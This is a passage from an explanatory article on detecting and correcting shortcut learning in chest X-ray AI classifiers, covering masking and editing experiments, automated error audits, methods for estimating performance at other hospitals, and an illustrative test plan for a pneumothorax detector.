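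They recommend publishing this kind of baseline with every result on the COVID-19 repository. Like the hospital baseline for pneumonia, it measures how well the dataset's labels can be predicted without using signs of the disease.

The researchers behind *Mask of Truth* masked the images given to disease models. They used 93,203 X-rays from PadChest, the Spanish collection, with lung outlines drawn by software. A network trained on ordinary images had these AUCs for pleural effusion:

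| What the test images showed | AUC |
|---|---|
| Everything except the lungs | 0.86 |
| Only the lungs, cut along their outline | 0.47 |
| Only a rectangle around the lungs | 0.91 |

The network also did better without the lungs than with only the lungs for the other four findings tested. Reliance on the wrong signal may not fully explain these results. Some of the fluid in an effusion may fall outside the lung outline, and the network had not been trained on images showing only the lungs. Networks trained and tested on the same kind of masked image all had AUCs of at least 0.85 for effusion, including those given only the lungs. The lungs therefore contain useful evidence, and the 0.47 may partly reflect the unfamiliar images.

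The pneumonia result is harder to explain away, because pneumonia is in the lungs. Networks trained with the whole rectangle hidden still had an AUC of about 0.74, compared with 0.60 for a baseline that used only the patient's birth year, sex and X-ray view. The edges of the image must therefore contain further predictive information, perhaps tubes, printed text or other signs of a very ill patient.

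A network that does well on the lungs alone may still be using a shortcut, such as contrast or sharpness.

### Adding one disease to a healthy X-ray

An edited X-ray can look real and differ from the original in only one respect, while a blacked-out one doesn't resemble anything a hospital would produce. *RoentMod* combines a generator of synthetic chest X-rays with a program that alters an existing image to match a written request. Two radiologists judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic. Six of the requested findings each appeared in 89% to 99% of the images meant to show them. The researchers dropped two others, lung nodules and emphysema, which appeared in only 70% and 76%.

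The researchers record a model's scores for every finding before and after adding one disease to a healthy X-ray. If they add only a lung mass, the hernia score should stay the same.

All four existing models tested failed to some degree. Ark+, a large pre-trained model, did best overall, but adding a lung mass raised its typical score for each of the other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points. Scores from ElixrB, another large model, rose by 58 to 75 points for pneumonia and for fluid in the lungs.

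Some of this happened because the editor often enlarged the heart as well. It did so in 92% of the images in which it added fluid in the lungs, and in 35% to 50% of those in which it added something else. But medically unrelated additions were uncommon, so if the hernia score changed after an edit that added fluid, an added hernia is unlikely to be the reason.

The researchers then trained a new network on NIH images and edited copies of them. On CheXpert, its AUC for fluid in the lungs was 0.762, compared with 0.702 for an existing model trained on NIH images without the edited copies. Its AUC for pneumonia was 0.549, compared with 0.525. The largest gain was for hernias in the Boston collection, from 0.660 to 0.881, but this was not a fully external test because the image generator had learned from Boston X-rays.

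Training on edited images also introduced a new fault. Each edit added a single disease, and the network learned to underestimate one disease when another was present. A hospital would need to test such a network on patients with several diseases before using it.

The same method could test a pneumothorax detector by adding a chest drain to a healthy X-ray and checking whether the score rises. The *RoentMod* experiments added only diseases, so radiologists would first have to check that an image editor can add a convincing drain without changing the lung.

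### Letting software look for the failing group

An error audit depends on a person noticing a pattern. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, describe a program that searches for such patterns without access to the classifier's internals:

1. A pre-trained network converts each X-ray, its written report and the technical record stored with the file into a list of numbers.
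2. A clustering method groups cases that have similar numbers, the same label and the same prediction, which brings similar errors together.
3. The program compares reports or records from a group of errors with those from correctly classified images that have the same label, and lists the words that are more common among the errors.

To test the program, the researchers trained classifiers to have known faults. For a classifier that detects pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), they made tubes and other devices correlate with the absence of the condition, the reverse of the pattern in hospital archives. The table shows how often the planted feature appeared among all misclassified images and among the ten images most typical of the group the program found.

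| Planted fault | All errors | Group found from images alone | Best combination of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices linked to the label | 47% | 57% | 64% (image and technical record) |
| Side views rare among enlarged hearts in training | 30% | 62% | 91% (technical record alone) |
| Wrong labels on 30% of abnormal frontal views | 67% | 67% | 74% (report and technical record) |

The improvement for the first fault is small. An auditor who looked at ten images would see devices in about six instead of five. The word list was more useful, because it consistently included terms such as "tube" and "line". The 91% for side views is less impressive than it looks, since the technical record already states the view.

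Even these figures are probably optimistic. The researchers kept only classifiers whose accuracy was at least ten percentage points lower for the affected group. The program could also return up to five groups, and they reported the one in which the planted feature was most common. An auditor who doesn't know the fault can't choose the group that way.

Requiring several detection methods to agree has a different drawback, because a rule strict enough to prevent false alarms could miss a cue that is almost certainly there. Cajas and colleagues found that requiring at least seven of 12 detectors to agree never raised a false alarm on artificial data without a shortcut. But on the Boston X-rays, only five or six of their 13 detectors flagged the patient's sex, which networks can usually identify easily from a chest X-ray.

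### Estimating the score at a hospital that has shared no data

A developer without access to outside images can still estimate how far a model's score will fall on them. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues do this in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* (2024) by shuffling the pixels of every image at random. A shuffled X-ray shows no anatomy, but it has the same number of pixels at each brightness as the original. If a network trained on shuffled images can still predict the disease, it must be using differences in overall brightness or contrast, which often come from the scanner and its settings.

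The researchers treat everything this network achieves above chance as unreliable, and subtract it from the ordinary score:

estimated outside AUC = ordinary AUC − (shuffled AUC − 0.5)

They tested the formula on X-rays, CT scans, heart tracings, lung sounds and hospital discharge summaries (for text, they shuffled words and letters). These are some of the results:

| Training data | Ordinary AUC | Shuffled AUC | Estimated outside AUC | Actual outside AUC |
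|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR (Boston) | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 on CheXpert, 0.76 on NIH |
| CheXpert | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 on MIMIC-CXR, 0.76 on NIH |
| Public COVID-19 X-rays | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 in Toronto |
| CT scans of scarred or inflamed lungs | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 in another department |
| Heart tracings | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 at another hospital |

The COVID-19 row supports the method most strongly. Using only the public data, a developer could have estimated that the AUC would fall from 0.99 to about 0.68. For CheXpert, though, the ordinary AUC was closer to the outside results than the method's estimate was.

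Ong Ly and colleagues write that their estimates come within 4% of the outside result on average. In that average, estimates that are too high cancel out ones that are too low. The average size of the errors regardless of direction, calculated from their figures, is about 0.05, still much smaller than the 0.19 for the ordinary score.

The subtraction assumes that brightness cues fail at other hospitals and that a network's gains from real evidence and from shortcuts add together. The first assumption was well supported, since networks trained on shuffled data had an average AUC of only 0.52 on shuffled data from elsewhere. The second is doubtful, because a network may score 0.85 by using the lungs even if brightness alone would have given it 0.63. The formula would then subtract performance that never depended on the shortcut, which may help to explain why most of the estimates were too low.

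The method may miss a chest drain because a thin tube changes few pixels and shuffling destroys its shape. Like an external test, even a correct estimate of the outside AUC would not expose a model's reliance on drains.

### How reliable are saliency maps?

Saliency maps are the most familiar of these tools, but they can fail a basic check. Replacing a trained network's parameters with random numbers erases everything it learned about disease, so its maps should change completely. The *RoentMod* preprint cites studies in which some maps stayed almost identical. Such a map probably reflects the edges and outlines in the X-ray, and would look equally convincing whether or not the network used the lungs.

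A systematic review, *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, adds that maps can be unstable and change with how the images were prepared. It advises against treating the maps as proof that a model is safe.

Someone also has to interpret the maps. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of detection methods, stresses that spurious features are hard to identify without subject expertise. Maps may help least when nobody knows what to look for, as the title of *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) suggests.

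Saliency maps are still an easy way to spot possible shortcuts, as they were for the COVID-19 models, but an editing experiment is worth running even when the map looks reassuring.

### Removing a known shortcut

Once developers have found a shortcut, they can try to train a network that doesn't use it. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* compares ways of doing this. In the chest X-ray experiment, the researchers selected CheXpert images so that a patient's sex matched the label for pleural effusion in 95% of the training set. They tested each network on the original test images and on a set that reversed the link between sex and effusion.

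The simplest correction is rebalancing, which shows the network the rare combinations of sex and diagnosis more often. Adversarial training is the method that Janizek and colleagues used against the X-ray view, applied here to sex. Other methods divide the network's internal output into a part z₁ for the disease and a part z₂ for sex, and minimise

L = prediction loss + λ D(z₁, z₂)

where D measures how much one part reveals about the other and λ sets the size of the penalty. The researchers tried several measures, including distance correlation and mutual information. The last column of the table is the accuracy with which a simple classifier could identify sex from the disease part, where 50% is chance.

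| Correction | AUC, original test images | AUC, link with sex reversed | Sex identified from the disease part |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% |
| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% |

Reversing the link made the uncorrected network perform worse than chance. Rebalancing alone recovered nearly all of the lost performance, although it left a good deal of information about sex in the disease part. Methods that removed more of that information had almost the same AUC, so the remaining information seems to have done little harm here. This fits the earlier evidence that a network can encode an attribute without using it.

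The two most thorough methods differed greatly in cost. Distance correlation with rebalancing took three minutes to train, and mutual information took 52.

None of these methods removes a shortcut that the developer hasn't identified. They all need a label for the cue on every training image, which is easy for sex but not for chest drains, contrast or sharpness. The researchers also warn that a network may switch to a different shortcut when it loses the first one. Their reversed test would not reveal this switch, because it changes only the link with sex.

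Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared correction methods under harder conditions, with little data and a very strong shortcut. Most of the methods needed labels showing which images had the misleading cue. Software that clusters images by their saliency maps struggled to supply these labels when the features were complex or the exceptions very rare. The most consistent method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, adds edited images to the training data and doesn't need the labels.

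They also found that developers may be unable to tell which correction worked best. Suppose the cue matches the label in 95% of 200 tuning images. Only ten images are exceptions, so each one changes the accuracy on exceptions by ten percentage points, and a developer could easily pick the wrong model by chance.

### What developers have to show

Several checklists list what researchers should report about a medical AI study. CLAIM covers AI in medical imaging, TRIPOD+AI covers prediction models, and STARD-AI covers studies of diagnostic accuracy. Good reporting would have made the early COVID-19 papers easier to check. But a team can describe its test set in full without knowing that most of the patients in it with collapsed lungs have chest drains.

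Ong Ly and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no laws on machine-learning practice were universally accepted, and pointed instead to guiding principles from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Health Canada and the UK's medicines regulator. The fourth principle is to keep training and test sets separate and to consider the site where the data were acquired. Considering the site could have exposed the pneumonia model's failure, but separating the sets alone wouldn't have.

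*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* lists the EU's AI Act, World Health Organization guidelines and FDA oversight as emerging frameworks that stress robustness, fairness and transparency. Those aims are broad, and a hospital choosing a product needs more specific evidence. For a pneumothorax detector, it could ask the vendor for results on patients without a drain and for the false-alarm rate on patients who have a drain but no collapsed lung. Annalise's staff published the first for their product but not the second.

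Hospitals also need to test a product on their own patients. In *Deep learning for tubes and lines detection in critical illness*, Saiviroonporn, Tongdee and Wongveerasin found that a model trained elsewhere on X-rays of general patients had limited success in their intensive-care unit. They recommend testing commercial AI locally too, especially for critically ill patients.

Local tests should use the same threshold that the hospital will use. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* cites a program for detecting abnormal chest X-rays whose specificity ranged from 0.566 to 1.000 across five datasets at a single threshold. Per 1,000 healthy patients, the program would raise 434 false alarms at the lowest specificity and none at the highest.

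A product that passes its tests can still get worse if the hospital changes its scanners, its procedures or the patients it treats. Ong Ly and colleagues therefore recommend combining tests before deployment with monitoring afterwards. If the monitoring takes its labels from radiologists' reports, the labels will lack any findings the reports omit. Radiologists who see the program's answer before writing the report may also repeat its mistakes. A hospital can avoid both problems by asking a radiologist to reread a sample of images without seeing the report or the program's output.

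### A test plan for a pneumothorax detector

Suppose a company has trained a network on X-rays from two hospitals, and the network has an AUC of 0.90 on the internal test. The company wants emergency departments to use it to move patients with an untreated collapsed lung to the front of the reading queue. All the results below are invented, and the tests are ordered from cheapest to most expensive.

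1. **Look at the images (an afternoon).** A radiologist inspects 100 positive and 100 negative test images, and finds drains in 70 of the positives and five of the negatives. By the same formula as for the hospitals, a program that detected only drains would have an AUC of ½ + (0.70 − 0.05)/2 = 0.825. The network's 0.90 now looks much less impressive. The radiologist also notes any positive images in which she can't see a collapsed lung.

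2. **Predict the label without the image (a day).** The developers fit a simple model to the hospital, department, scanner, X-ray view, age and sex. Its AUC is 0.74. Since patients in different departments also differ in how often they have drains, the developers can't add this figure to the result from the first step, but both show how much a network could achieve without using the lungs.

3. **Retrain on altered images (a few days of computing).** A network trained on shuffled pixels has an AUC of 0.62, so the estimated AUC at other hospitals is 0.90 − 0.12 = 0.78. A network trained with the lungs and the space around them hidden has an AUC of 0.80. Both results are warnings that the data contain shortcuts, and neither shows that the original network uses them.

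4. **Label the drains (about a week).** Trained annotators collect 100 test images for each combination of drain and collapsed lung. If 5% of negative images have a drain, they will have to look through about 2,000 to find 100. The developers then compare the groups:

| Collapsed lung | No collapsed lung | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| With a drain | Without a drain | 0.96 |
| Without a drain | Without a drain | 0.81 |
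| With a drain | With a drain | 0.79 |
| Without a drain | With a drain | 0.57 |

The developers stop because of the last row, which shows that the network barely ranks patients with an untreated collapsed lung above patients who have a drain and no collapsed lung. As the results from Seah and Rueckel and their colleagues suggest, they retrain it with drains as a separate label and with outlines of the trapped air, then repeat this step.

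5. **Audit the errors (several weeks of radiologists' time).** Radiologists review every missed case without a drain and record its size, whether the patient was lying down and what other devices were visible. They also add drains to healthy images with an editing program, or remove them from images of treated patients, to check that the score hardly changes.

6. **Test at another hospital (months).** The test uses emergency patients X-rayed before any treatment, with labels from radiologists who look at the images, and a threshold fixed in advance. To measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points, the developers need 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05², or about 138, untreated cases. If one in 200 emergency X-rays shows a collapsed lung, they will need about 27,600 X-rays. Searching several years of records is faster than waiting for new patients.

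7. **Run it silently, then monitor it (for as long as the hospital uses it).** For the first few months, the program scores every X-ray but doctors don't see the results. The hospital counts how many untreated cases would have moved up the queue and how many patients with drains would have moved ahead of them. After launch, it keeps checking a sample of images from patients without drains, and repeats the fourth step whenever it buys a new scanner or updates the software that processes its X-rays.
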